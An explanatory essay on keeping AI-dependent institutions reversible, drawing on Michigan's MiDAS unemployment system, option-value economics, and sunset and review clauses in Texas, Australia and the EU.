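# Sunset clauses, replaceable parts and other ways to keep AI-shaped institutions reversible

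## What it means for an institution to be reversible

An institution's reversibility is its practical ability to undo or replace an arrangement without excessive expense or disruption. An institution can hold the legal power to do this for years without being able to use it. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because public bodies and firms now build AI systems into their rules, procedures and staffing, and some of those systems may turn out to pursue the wrong goal. The proposed safeguards include laws that expire unless renewed, compulsory reviews, staff who can still do the work by hand, replaceable components, contracts that let an institution leave a supplier, rights to contest decisions, and readable reasons for AI-drafted rules. All of them take money or effort at the start, and they help only if people use them.

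### How an AI system becomes part of an institution

Offices often adopt AI systems to relieve a shortage. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian federal government's public register of AI systems, found that departments repeatedly cited a lack of staff, procedural burdens and chronic workload to justify them. Departments also adopted systems that others had developed and relied on a small number of foreign suppliers. The organisation then changes to fit the system. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), drawing on earlier research into digital government, argues that the benefits come only when structure, governance and culture change too. If that is right, the offices that benefit most from their AI systems will also have the most changes to reverse if they stop using them.

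A hypothetical benefits office pays unemployment benefit in one region. It buys a model from a supplier to give each new claim a risk score from 0 to 100. In the first year, caseworkers read the score alongside the file and often ignore it. Then the office makes it a rule that staff pay claims scoring below 70 at once and send the rest to an investigator. Three years on, the score appears in the staff manual, letters to claimants and the ministry's targets. Forty of the hundred caseworkers have left, and the office has not replaced them because most claims no longer need a caseworker. The claims history is stored in the supplier's own format. The contract renews automatically every year, so the model stays unless someone decides to remove it.

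Suppose the supplier trained the model on old cases in which investigators had found overpayments. Nobody had kept a record of the people the office wrongly turned away, so the training data did not include them. The office says its goal is to pay the right people the right amount, but its embedded objective (the goal the AI system in effect pursues inside the institution, whatever the institution's stated goal) is to keep overpayments low. The head of the office has full authority to end this tomorrow, but she would need investigators she no longer employs, a manual nobody has written and data she cannot read without the supplier's help. She would also have to explain a year of worse-looking figures to the ministry.

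Her office is in institutional lock-in because it keeps an arrangement it would no longer choose, either because changing it would take too much money or effort or because nobody acts. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses a stricter definition, under which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The looser definition suits offices better, since they can nearly always switch to some alternative if they spend enough money or effort. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), citing the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination effects, sunk costs, routines and governance arrangements.

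Timing makes this worse. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* sets out a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but cannot yet see why they should. By the time they can see why, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. In the benefits office, those groups would include the supplier and the budget officials who have already counted the savings.

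### Stopping, correcting, repealing and reversing

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to flag fraud and remove human review from the claims process. MiDAS is older than today's AI models, but it became established in the agency in much the way described above. Bridge Michigan reported that a budget that year eliminated more than 500 agency jobs; another Bridge Michigan article said the agency lost 400 employees, a third of its workforce, a year earlier. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Associated Press (2017) reported that state reviewers later examined 22,427 of the cases and found an error rate of 93 percent.

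From August 2015 the Michigan agency had its staff make fraud findings instead of MiDAS, according to a second Associated Press (2017) report. Stopping a system in this way depends on what *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls institutional control. Identifiable people need the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should halt, as well as the technical means of halting it. But stopping is only part of reversal, which also includes carrying on the work afterward. If the invented office switches off its scoring model, it still has claims to pay the next day. The Michigan agency ended only one function and kept running everything else through MiDAS.

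Correcting a single decision reverses even less. Felicia Christian, a Michigan teaching assistant, received a demand for nearly $100,000 after the agency's computer system accused her of fraud, and administrative judges cleared her in a series of appeals in 2018 and 2019. When she lost her job again in 2020, Bridge Michigan reported, the state began taking nearly $300 out of her benefits every two weeks towards a debt that she thought the judges had settled. Compensation is limited in the same way. University of Michigan STPP (2024), from the university's science and technology policy programme, describes a $20 million settlement that wrongly accused residents waited almost nine years to get. The money made up for past losses but did not change the computer system.

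*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts individual actions by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, into five classes according to what somebody could restore or compensate afterwards. In one example, a saved copy may bring back a private file after an unwanted edit, but restoring the old version can erase work that a colleague has done since. Later work also complicates reversal in institutions, which largely consist of it. The benefits office could delete its threshold rule in an afternoon, but the letters, targets and budgets that assume a score would remain.

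Repealing or amending a law changes what an office may do, but that too may not be enough. In January 2017 Governor Rick Snyder signed a ban on fraud determinations without human verification. The law put a person back at the end of the process but did not change how MiDAS selected claims at the start. MiDAS stayed in use, and in the spring of 2020 it flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims and froze payments for weeks or months. Criminal rings were filing false claims at the time, so some unknown share of those flags was correct.

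### Tran's two conditions

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of the literature on national control over AI, proposes two conditions for reversibility that also work well for single offices.

The first condition, which Tran calls authoritative corrigibility, requires that evidence of a problem reach someone with the power to change practice. This takes a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical means to carry out that response. An advisory panel fails the condition if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. The second condition, retained option value, requires that a feasible alternative remain after the original commitment. The alternative could be another provider, a modified system, a return to simpler technology, or an end to the application while the service continues.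 Feasibility has to be judged for a particular decision, level of service, budget and time horizon. Tran counts a tested data export or a funded continuity plan as good evidence of an alternative, and a list of other vendors or a right to terminate as weaker evidence.

An institution can meet some of the conditions for reversibility without meeting others. In one hypothetical hospital, a committee can order the suspension of a system, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. In another, moving to a new system would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Tran's framework is a synthesis of other people's research, and nobody has yet tested it on individual institutions.

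Michigan closely resembles the first hospital. In June 2019 a new governor put Steve Gray in charge of the unemployment agency. Gray had been an advocate for claimants and had helped to expose the false accusations, so the evidence could hardly have reached a better-informed official. He told lawmakers that "that system shoots us in the foot". Yet the state kept extending its contract with the developer, FAST Enterprises, a year at a time, and during the pandemic it asked the firm for more than 150 changes to the program. The contract was due to expire in August 2020, and Gray acknowledged that Michigan was not well placed to replace the vendor by then.

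A replacement contract followed in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). State of Michigan (2026) set the launch of the benefits portion for 9 November 2026, more than seven years after Gray's appointment. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* describes the launch, which came after a week offline. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from cost and how much from the pandemic or inattention. Some of it would have happened without any automated fraud detection, because large benefits systems are slow to replace. WKBW's *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments* reports that New York's replacement for a system more than fifty years old cost $188 million, took nearly a decade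 and was expected to require nine to twelve days offline. Automation makes replacement more expensive when the people who knew how to decide claims have left.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which ordinary institutional processes can no longer rebuild lost human expertise. The paper is speculative, set around 2049, and leaves the location of the threshold as an open research question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more guarded about what delegation proves, since people who delegate a great deal may still keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. According to Carnegie UK's summary, *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues examined 61 cancelled government projects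 across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe in *Automating Public Services* (2022). Because the researchers selected projects that governments had cancelled, the study shows that reversal happens but not how often.

### Option value

Tran borrows the phrase "option value" from economics, where it has an exact meaning. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 in a paper on preserving natural environments. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached it independently, with a ring road through the forests around Paris as the example. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now or wait one period. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain until the second period begins. Write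 D for the second-period benefit of having developed, P for that of having preserved, and E for an expected value. Then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The first term is the value the planner can expect if she learns first and then chooses, and the second is the value she can expect if she chooses now, based on averages. Suppose D will be either 10 or −6, with equal odds, and P is 0. Development is worth 2 on average, so a planner who chooses now builds. A planner who waits builds only if D is 10, which gives her 5 on average, so the option value is 5 − 2 = 3. The option value can never be negative, because choosing with more information cannot give a worse result on average than choosing without it. Waiting may still be a mistake if it means giving up large benefits in the first period.

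Fisher also points out that the option to postpone has value only because the planner learns by waiting, and that what she learns is valuable only because she still has the flexibility to act on it. This fits institutions closely, and the two requirements are very nearly Tran's two conditions. But the model assumes that a planner who has learned the facts then makes the best choice. Real offices often don't, so a usable test has to allow for poor choices.

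### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard with an upfront cost c is worth having if

p · u · (L − k) > c.

Here p is the chance that the embedded objective is flawed. The rate of use, u, is the probability that people use the safeguard when the arrangement it guards is flawed. L is the loss that reversal would avoid. The cost of reversing, k, includes the switching cost, which is everything an institution must spend or lose to move from one system or supplier to another.

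Suppose the benefits office puts the chance of a flaw at 0.3, the avoidable loss at 20 million and the cost of reversal at 5 million. If the office always uses the safeguard when it should, the safeguard's expected benefit is 0.3 × 1 × (20 − 5) = 4.5 million. If it does so only one time in five, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 million, even if the text of the provision is identical. A safeguard that costs 2 million is worth having in the first case but not the second, and it breaks even if the office uses it about 44% of the time it should.

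The safeguards divide according to which of these quantities they mainly change.

| Safeguard | What it is | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a rule, body or power on a set date unless someone renews it | Raises u |
| Review clause | A provision that requires an evaluation by a set date but leaves the rule in force whatever happens | Raises u |
| Contestability | The ability of an affected person to challenge a decision before someone with the authority to change it | Raises u |
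| Statement of reasons | A text that says why an institution made a rule, on what evidence and against which alternatives | Raises u |
| Manual fallback | A maintained way of doing the work without the AI system | Lowers k |
| Module | A part that an office can change without changing the others, because it meets them only through a fixed interface | Lowers k |
| Exit option | A legal, contractual and practical route for leaving a supplier or system while the service continues | Lowers k |

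Because the terms multiply, a safeguard of one sort can be nearly worthless without one of the other. At a rate of use of 0.2, cutting the cost of reversal from 5 to 2 raises the left side only from 0.9 to 1.08, while raising the rate of use to 0.5 with the cost still at 5 brings it to 2.25. If reversal costs 18, even a clause that the office uses every time is worth only 0.6, and if k exceeds L, the office does better to live with the flaw. The division in the table isn't strict, because people are readier to reverse something when the cost is low, so a good fallback probably raises u as well.

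The test is crude. Nobody knows p or L precisely in advance. The test also assumes that the office would never reverse without the safeguard. If the office would sometimes have reversed anyway, only the improvement over that counts. The test also leaves out the harm from reversing a sound arrangement.

### Three levels of use

"Use" can mean that the office carried out the procedure, that a change followed, or that the change removed the flaw. In the formula, u refers only to the third. Most records cover the first, because a finished review produces a document, while removing a flaw may not.

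The levels can differ widely. Suppose the benefits office completes 90 percent of its scheduled reviews of flawed arrangements, 40 percent of those reviews lead to a change, and half of the changes fix the problem. Its annual report could truthfully give a completion rate of 90 percent, but the rate of use that matters is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. With the earlier figures, that makes the safeguard worth 0.81. Michigan reached the second level, and part of the third, in August 2015, when staff took over the fraud findings. This ended the practice of making fraud findings without human review, but not the tendency to flag far too many claims, which Gray was still describing to lawmakers five years later.

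Activity at the first level can even do harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution opens a formal channel for objections, rarely upholds any, and uses the channel's existence to justify delegating more. This is a conjecture about a possible future, but the mechanism doesn't require advanced technology.

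A safeguard that leads to few changes has not necessarily failed. Suppose that a hundred offices review their scoring models and six replace them. The rate of change is 6 percent, but the rate of use, here the share of flawed models that were replaced, depends on how many were flawed. It is 0.2 if thirty models were flawed, including the six, and 1 if only those six were. An office that expects a review may also fix a fault beforehand, leaving nothing for the review to change. Tran adds that a procedure that confirms a decision can still be worthwhile if it provides justified assurance or protects someone's procedural right, and that a correction route can be sound even if no incident has yet required it.

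A change may have nothing to do with the safeguard. As Tran points out, an office can drop a supplier because the price rose or the budget shrank. Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of how many arrangements were flawed to begin with or, failing that, a record that traces one concern from the person who raised it, to the official who answered it, to what the office did next.

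## Sunset clauses, which end a rule unless it is renewed

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* distinguishes a specific sunset provision, which covers part or all of one statute, from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies or programmes on a timetable of review and renewal. It also gives an example of a rule that lasted more than 500 years without either. From 1264 the University of Oxford made candidates for the Master of Arts swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. The university considered dropping the oath in 1651 but kept it for no clear reason, and abolished it only in 1827, when nobody could explain where it had come from. If the oath had carried an end date, someone would have had to explain it in order to keep it.

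### Reversing the default

An ordinary law stays in force until someone repeals it, and repeal usually requires several people or bodies to agree. In an American state, these are normally the two chambers of the legislature and the governor. Each is a veto holder, meaning it can block a bill, although the legislature has the power to override a governor's veto.

Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of wanting a particular rule gone, and each decides independently. Repeal requires all three to want the rule gone, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. If the rule has a sunset clause, renewal requires all three to want to keep it, which also happens 12.5% of the time, so the rule ends 87.5% of the time.

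The three veto holders hold the same opinions with or without a sunset clause. They agree to end the rule 12.5% of the time, agree to keep it 12.5% of the time, and disagree the remaining 75%. The sunset clause changes only what happens when they disagree, because the rule then ends instead of staying in force. The rule therefore ends 87.5% of the time with a sunset clause and 12.5% of the time without one. More generally, if each of n veto holders independently has a chance q of wanting the rule gone, ordinary repeal succeeds with probability qⁿ, and a rule with a sunset clause ends with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

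| Chance that each wants the rule gone | Ordinary repeal succeeds | Rule ends under a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

The clause has a drawback, which the top row shows. Each veto holder there is 90% likely to want to keep the rule, yet it still ends more than a quarter of the time. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the three decide independently. If each were 50% likely to want to keep the rule but they always agreed, it would end half the time under either system. Politicians from the same party who have read the same report often do agree, so the real gap is smaller than the example suggests.

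As with disagreement, if a legislature never gets round to passing a bill, an ordinary rule stays in force but a rule with a sunset clause expires. Sunset clauses are therefore a natural candidate for addressing the form of institutional lock-in in which nobody acts although everybody has the power to.

### The record in Texas and other states

Colorado adopted the first state sunset law in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the Texas system. State law gives an agency a termination date. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff review it, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, hears testimony and votes on its recommendations. A bill to continue the agency then goes through the normal legislative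 process. If it passes, the agency typically gets another 12 years. If it fails, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business, unless the legislature moves its functions elsewhere. The schedule covers 134 entities over the next 12 years, a few of which, such as river authorities, are reviewed but don't face abolition.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has conducted 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The report lists 42 agencies and programmes that the state abolished outright, and another 54 that it abolished while transferring or consolidating their functions. These equal about 7% and 9% of the number of reviews, but the comparison is rough because a review of one agency can lead to the end of a programme inside it. An agency that has existed since the 1970s may also have been reviewed several times, so the share of agencies that eventually closed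 is probably higher than the share of reviews that led to a closure.

The most recent well-known case, the Texas Lottery Commission, belongs in the second group. The legislature abolished the commission in 2025 by declining to pass its sunset bill. Reviewers had found that the commission was passive in critical functions and lacked a clear vision of its future. The lottery continued because a separate bill moved it and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. Lawmakers also ordered a further, limited review of the lottery for 2028–29. The procedure did lead to a change, but it is too early to know whether that change removed the flaw.

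Almost every state has tried something similar. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, report that 47 states had adopted a sunset law at some point and that five of them had repealed it. Florida, which is still in their main tables, became the sixth when it dropped its law in 2011. The total of 47 is generous because it includes states that only allow legislators to attach an end date to a particular law. A count from the same tables gives 33 states with a general system of review in 2010, including Wyoming, which is also on the list of repeals.

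Baugus and Bose also gathered results from 11 states, mostly for the years between 2005 and 2014. The states eliminated a board or law after 104 of 505 reviews (21%). Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate is about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing.

### Why most of them survive

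If three independent veto holders had each decided by coin toss, 87.5% of these bodies would have disappeared. One reason they did not is that most probably had more than even support to begin with. Baugus and Bose offer another explanation, that the legislature uses the end date mainly to bargain.

In this account, a legislature sets up an agency to carry out its wishes, and the governor's administration then runs it. Over the years the agency drifts towards what the governor wants. The legislature can object, but its main means of control is the budget, and an agency usually sits inside a larger department. Few people will believe a threat to cut a whole department's funding to discipline one licensing board. Most state legislators also work part-time, so the administration knows far more about the agency than they do.

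In a simple example, an agency's policy is a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The legislature prefers 2, the governor prefers 8, and the agency has drifted to 8. The legislature would rather have no agency than one above 6, and the governor would rather have none than one below 3. Without a sunset clause, the governor can veto any bill that moves the policy, so it stays at 8. With one, the agency expires unless the legislature votes to renew it, and the legislature won't renew it at 8. Both sides prefer anything between 3 and 6 to losing the agency, so they renew it somewhere in that range. A count of terminated agencies would miss this change in policy.

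Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission says that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. After its 2018–19 review of alcohol regulation, for instance, the state cut the kinds of licences and permits from 75 to 36. The laws governing them had barely changed since 1935. Baugus and Bose examined a small sample, which they call nonscientific, and found that seven reviews led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to abolition and one to deferral. They quote a Texas senator who complained that legislators rarely get answers from an agency unless it needs their votes to survive.

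The bargaining works only if an agency is terminated now and then. Texas once let its dental licensing board expire when the board failed to reach a compromise the legislature wanted with another board. Baugus and Bose think such cases are frequent enough to keep the threat credible, but they have not shown it directly, since nobody can say how many of the Texas recommendations the legislature would have adopted anyway. The financial evidence is mixed. The Texas commission, assessing its own work, claims $17 in savings and revenue for every $1 the state has spent on it since 1985. Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and states without them. Both could be true if the states with the most waste were the ones that adopted the laws.

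Dependence on a programme reduces terminations in a different way. Some public functions have to continue whatever legislators think of the body performing them, so when that body expires, its work tends to move to another one. Maryland terminated its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with electric current, after a 2002 review found too few licence holders to support a separate board. It then created a committee under the nursing board to do the same job.

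Sunset clauses also create openings for self-interested bargaining, because every interested party knows when to lobby. The regulated profession, the agency's staff and its board all gain from renewal, while the people who would gain from expiry are often scattered and unaware of the vote. Legislators might pretend to doubt an agency's future to attract donations. Baugus and Bose initially expected this to be the main purpose of sunset laws, and looked for signs of it in how states choose the committees that decide on renewal. Of the 25 states with usable information, five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four involved the legislature's leaders, and only one did both. This made them doubt their theory, but the evidence is weak because they did not measure donations or lobbying around renewal dates. Their more persuasive argument is that a legislature is unlikely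 to set up a regulator just for a chance to collect favours once a decade.

The supplier of an AI system would have every advantage that a licensed profession has, and would also hold much of the data on how well the system works. The Texas procedure addresses part of this problem by having staff who work for neither the agency nor its contractors report first. But it leaves a gap for automated decisions, because the commission does not intervene in individual cases and may not accept written comments or testimony that contain their details. A person whom a scoring model has wrongly refused could criticise the agency's rules in general but would have to challenge the refusal itself elsewhere.

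### Australia's ten-year expiry

Australia's national government applies sunset dates to a much larger and more routine set of rules. Under a 2003 law, most legislative instruments (regulations and other rules that ministers and agencies make under powers delegated by Parliament) end automatically about ten years after registration, on either 1 April or 1 October. The Attorney-General gives Parliament a list of the affected instruments up to 18 months ahead, and the department responsible for each one decides whether to replace it, repeal it or let it lapse.

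The official evaluation is the Attorney-General's Department's *Report on the Operation of the Sunsetting Provisions in the Legislation Act* (2017). *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* quotes its main figures. Of the 2,024 instruments on successive lists, departments had allowed 413 to lapse, repealed 340 and replaced 462, a total of 1,215, or about 60%.

The remaining 809 instruments did not necessarily all escape. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments* show 414 instruments due to sunset in April and October 2018, after the review reported. These may account for about half of the remainder. Of the 1,215 instruments whose fate was settled, 62% ended without a replacement. The final proportion was probably lower, since departments can get rid of an obsolete rule faster than they can rewrite a useful one.

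Even so, Australian instruments seem to end far more often than American boards, probably because many of them had no defenders. A board has members and staff who want it to continue, while a forgotten regulation about a discontinued scheme has nobody to ask for its renewal. Sunset clauses are therefore very good at clearing away rules that no one cares about. They may work less well on an AI system that has changed an office's staffing and targets, because plenty of people will care about keeping it.

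The government treated the large instruments differently. In late 2016 it exempted the Migration Regulations, which govern the visas of millions of people, from their October 2018 expiry. The immigration minister later told a Senate committee that remaking them would be expensive and would create uncertainty for visa holders, applicants and employers, and that the department already kept them up to date. Argument, the committee's legal adviser at the time, found this reasoning inconsistent, because if regular amendments had kept the regulations current, remaking them should have taken little work. He also pointed out that almost any department with complicated rules could make the same case.

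In August 2017 the government exempted another 17 sets of regulations, including the Corporations Regulations, on the ground that expiry would cause commercial uncertainty. The Senate committee objected to both rounds of exemptions but allowed them to stand. The Attorney-General's Department's *2021-2022 Review of the Legislation Act 2003* (2021) records that the 2017 review then recommended that the criteria for exemption cover large and complex instruments in certain circumstances. The exemptions therefore removed from the system the rules that people depended on most and that would have taken the most work to rewrite.

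For instruments that stay in the system, renewal can be a formality. Australia's workplace safety code for the maritime industry was due to expire on 1 April 2017. On 23 March, the employment minister remade it for two more years without changing its content. The statement explaining the code to Parliament was two pages long, although the code itself had more than 200. The Attorney-General's Department, which is responsible for the whole sunset system, deferred the expiry of its own directions on government legal services by a year. It then replaced them three days before the new deadline, with a note that further updates would follow. Argument contrasts these bad examples with the Copyright Regulations, for which the responsible department published a draft, consulted widely and finished more than three months early. Nobody has counted how many of the 462 replacements resembled the bad examples.

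The risk of rubber-stamping is a serious objection, and the Australian evidence suggests that it depends partly on workload. For expiry dates from 2015 onwards, the lists have ranged from 77 instruments (April 2021) to 358 (October 2015), and the one for 1 October 2026 had 322. Baugus and Bose estimate that a proper review of an American board can take from several hundred to several thousand hours. An institution that gives every rule an end date without hiring anyone to examine the rules will get many two-page statements. It would be better to spend the same money on a few well-staffed reviews of the most important arrangements.

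### Short extensions and accidental lapses

Lawmakers who can't agree on whether to renew a rule often settle for a little more time. In the Australian state of Queensland, rules expire after ten years, but a regulation can exempt a rule for up to one year on certain grounds, according to the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly under section 56A of the Statutory Instruments Act*. One Queensland Government regulation changed the year in the state's exemption provisions from 2025 to 2026, and the next changed it to 2027. At the national level, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) lists deferrals of up to two years and "rollovers", which let either house of Parliament continue an instrument for ten years without anyone remaking it.

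A sunset clause can end a rule that lawmakers still support. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the federal government. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Although it had supporters in both parties, it lapsed on 30 September 2025, the same day that funding for much of the government ran out. Information shared before then stayed protected, but companies had to ask their lawyers whether it was still safe to share anything new. Congress revived the Act six weeks later in the bill that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026.

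The Act's merits had little to do with its lapse or renewal. Congress let it lapse during an argument about other things, then renewed it as part of a large package. A member who disliked the Act would have had to vote against reopening the government to stop it. The veto-holder arithmetic applies less well to packages of this kind, because nobody votes on the single rule. An eleven-week extension also leaves no time to study how a law has worked, and it makes firms reluctant to build anything that depends on it.

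Lawyers' main worry about sunset clauses is legal uncertainty. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns Australian departments that they cannot defer an instrument's expiry after it has lapsed, and that they need to take particular care when other rules cite the instrument or draw their authority from it. If the regulation that lets a benefits office act on a risk score expires on a Friday and nobody notices, people may be able to challenge every decision the office makes on Monday.

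Good drafting reduces the problem. Australia gives up to 18 months' notice and sends departments further lists at 12 and 6 months. Texas allows a year for winding up. A clause can also keep decisions made before the end date valid and specify what staff should do the day after. None of this helps much if legislators treat the date as a bargaining deadline and settle at the last minute.

### End dates in laws about AI

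Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is an early AI law with a built-in end date. It required some businesses and professionals to disclose their use of generative AI, and it created a state office for AI policy. The law took effect in May 2024 and was set to expire a year later. As that date approached, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement. This renewal with changes is close to what Baugus and Bose would predict. By then it was clear that businesses disliked parts of the law, but a year was hardly long enough to assess what it had achieved.

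Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act governs the sharing of government data. According to Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026), the official review of the Act recommended that Parliament amend it significantly rather than let it expire.

Both laws regulate what people do with data or AI, so their expiry would remove rules, possibly including good safeguards, and leave the systems running. A sunset clause protects an institution against a flawed AI system only if it ends the system's authority. For example, the ministry could give the benefits office a two-year permission to withhold payments based on a score. If nobody renewed the permission, the office would still be legally required to pay benefits, but caseworkers would have to make the decisions.

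The Texas system comes close to this. Its questions for every agency review now cover whether the agency uses AI, how it oversees that use, and how the AI affects its ability to do its job. An agency that needs a bill to survive has a strong reason to answer carefully, and the legislature can add conditions about AI to the bill. But because the whole agency expires, legislators who object to one model would have to threaten the entire office, which has the same weakness as budget threats. Also, an agency that adopts a model a year after its review may not have to answer those questions for another 11 years.

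A stricter proposal is to require a vote before the system goes into use. Twelve American states have a comparable process for new regulatory boards, called sunrise review. People who want a new board must first justify it with evidence, including an analysis of its costs and benefits. In 2019 San Francisco began requiring city departments to get approval from its elected Board of Supervisors before acquiring new surveillance technology. In 2024 the city's voters relaxed this rule for the police, who can now use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

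As with renewal, if three veto holders must all approve a system in advance and each is 50% likely to support it, it goes ahead 12.5% of the time. But prior approval offers no second chance, and the single vote comes when there is least evidence about how the system behaves. San Francisco's year of trial use for police tools produces that evidence, but officers may have come to rely on the tool by the end of it. A short first permission, followed by longer ones if the results are good, combines the two approaches. It would be slower and would certainly delay some useful systems.

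### When the office can no longer do without its model

This bargaining depends on the legislature being willing to let the arrangement end, and that willingness can disappear. In the earlier example of the invented benefits office, replacing the flawed model would cost 5 million and avoid a loss of 20 million. Suppose that 5 million is the cost three years after adoption, and that it rises by 3 million a year as caseworkers leave and other procedures come to rely on the model's score. The cost reaches 20 million in the eighth year and 26 million by a ten-year sunset date, when the legislature would lose 6 million by letting the permission expire. The office and its supplier can work this out too, so they have no reason to offer improvements in return for renewal.

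If the rule came up for renewal in the fourth year, the cost would be 8 million, and refusing renewal would still save 12 million. This supports terms much shorter than the 10 or 12 years that Australia and Texas use, though the flaw may not be visible that early. The figures are invented, and in a real office the cost might level off, but the choice of date should still depend on how fast evidence accumulates compared with how fast the office loses its alternatives.

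Michigan extended its MiDAS contract yearly, and each extension was in effect a decision to renew. But the annual end date gave the state very little leverage without another way to do the work, which a manual fallback is meant to provide.

What happens after a rule expires therefore matters as much as the date. If Australia's Migration Regulations had lapsed, millions of people would have been unsure of their visas, so the government removed the expiry date. Texas could let its Lottery Commission lapse because another department was ready to take over the games. Expiry could be similarly manageable for an AI system if it ended only part of the system's authority. The office might keep the score as advice but lose the power to withhold money because of it. Or the permission might end in one district first, so that the ministry could see the effects before it ends elsewhere. The supplier knows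 that legislators are more likely to let a rule expire when the consequences would be small than when they would be catastrophic.

Whoever drafts a sunset clause also has to decide who may grant exemptions. Australia originally listed most of its exemptions in an Act of Parliament. In 2015 it moved most of them into a regulation, which the government can amend without passing a bill, and a year later the government exempted the Migration Regulations that way. A Senate committee has since recommended moving the exemptions back into the Act. If the ministry that relies on an AI system can also exempt it from expiry, it will probably do so once the system has become hard to replace, leaving the end date to apply only to systems the ministry could easily give up.

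## Review clauses, which require a second look

Governments are reluctant to put an end date on a rule that millions of people depend on, as Australia was with its Migration Regulations. They can instead give the rule a review clause, which requires an evaluation. The rule stays in force even if the evaluation is late, or if it recommends repeal and nobody acts.

A review clause is therefore safer than automatic expiry, because it cannot end a good rule by accident, but it is weaker. In the earlier example, three veto holders who were each 50% likely to want a rule gone repealed it 12.5% of the time. A review can raise that figure only by changing their minds. A critical report that raised each one's chance to 80% would raise the chance of repeal to 51% (0.8³), but a report that none of them read would leave it at 12.5%.

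A review removes a flaw only if five things go right. The clause has to make clear what the review is for, someone has to have collected the data, the review has to arrive in time, the people with the power to act have to respond, and their response has to change something. If each of these has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the review removes the flaw about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making every review punctual would raise that only to 41%.

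Governments also tend to study a rule more before it takes effect than afterwards. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, cite figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Around 90% of its members require officials to assess at least some rules in advance, while 60% require some evaluation afterwards and only a quarter require it systematically.

### Unclear duties

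The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examines the European Union's review clauses in unusual detail. The European Commission proposes EU laws and carries out most of the reviews. The audit covers 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by four of the Commission's departments (directorates-general), those for the environment, industry, home affairs, and health and food safety. The auditors chose these departments for the number of reviews they handled and their range of experience, so the results may not hold for the whole Commission. The auditors also read all 34 laws that began in those departments and passed between July 2014 and the end of 2016.

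Of the 34 laws, 32 had a review clause. Only about two-thirds of the Commission's proposals had included one, and in several cases the European Parliament and the Council of member states, which pass EU laws together, added it. The clauses were often unclear about what they required. Some called for a "review", others for a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or a "report on the results of the application", and the three institutions had no agreed definitions of these terms. One law called for a full evaluation three years after it began to apply, while another allowed ten years for a report on implementation. Under a vague clause, a report that only lists which countries have adopted the law may count as a review, even if it doesn't assess whether the law works.

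American agencies have had an unclear duty to review rules for much longer. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers rules with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses and local governments. Agencies must review each new rule of this kind within ten years of publishing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008). *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that agencies should use the review to decide whether to keep, amend or rescind the rule.

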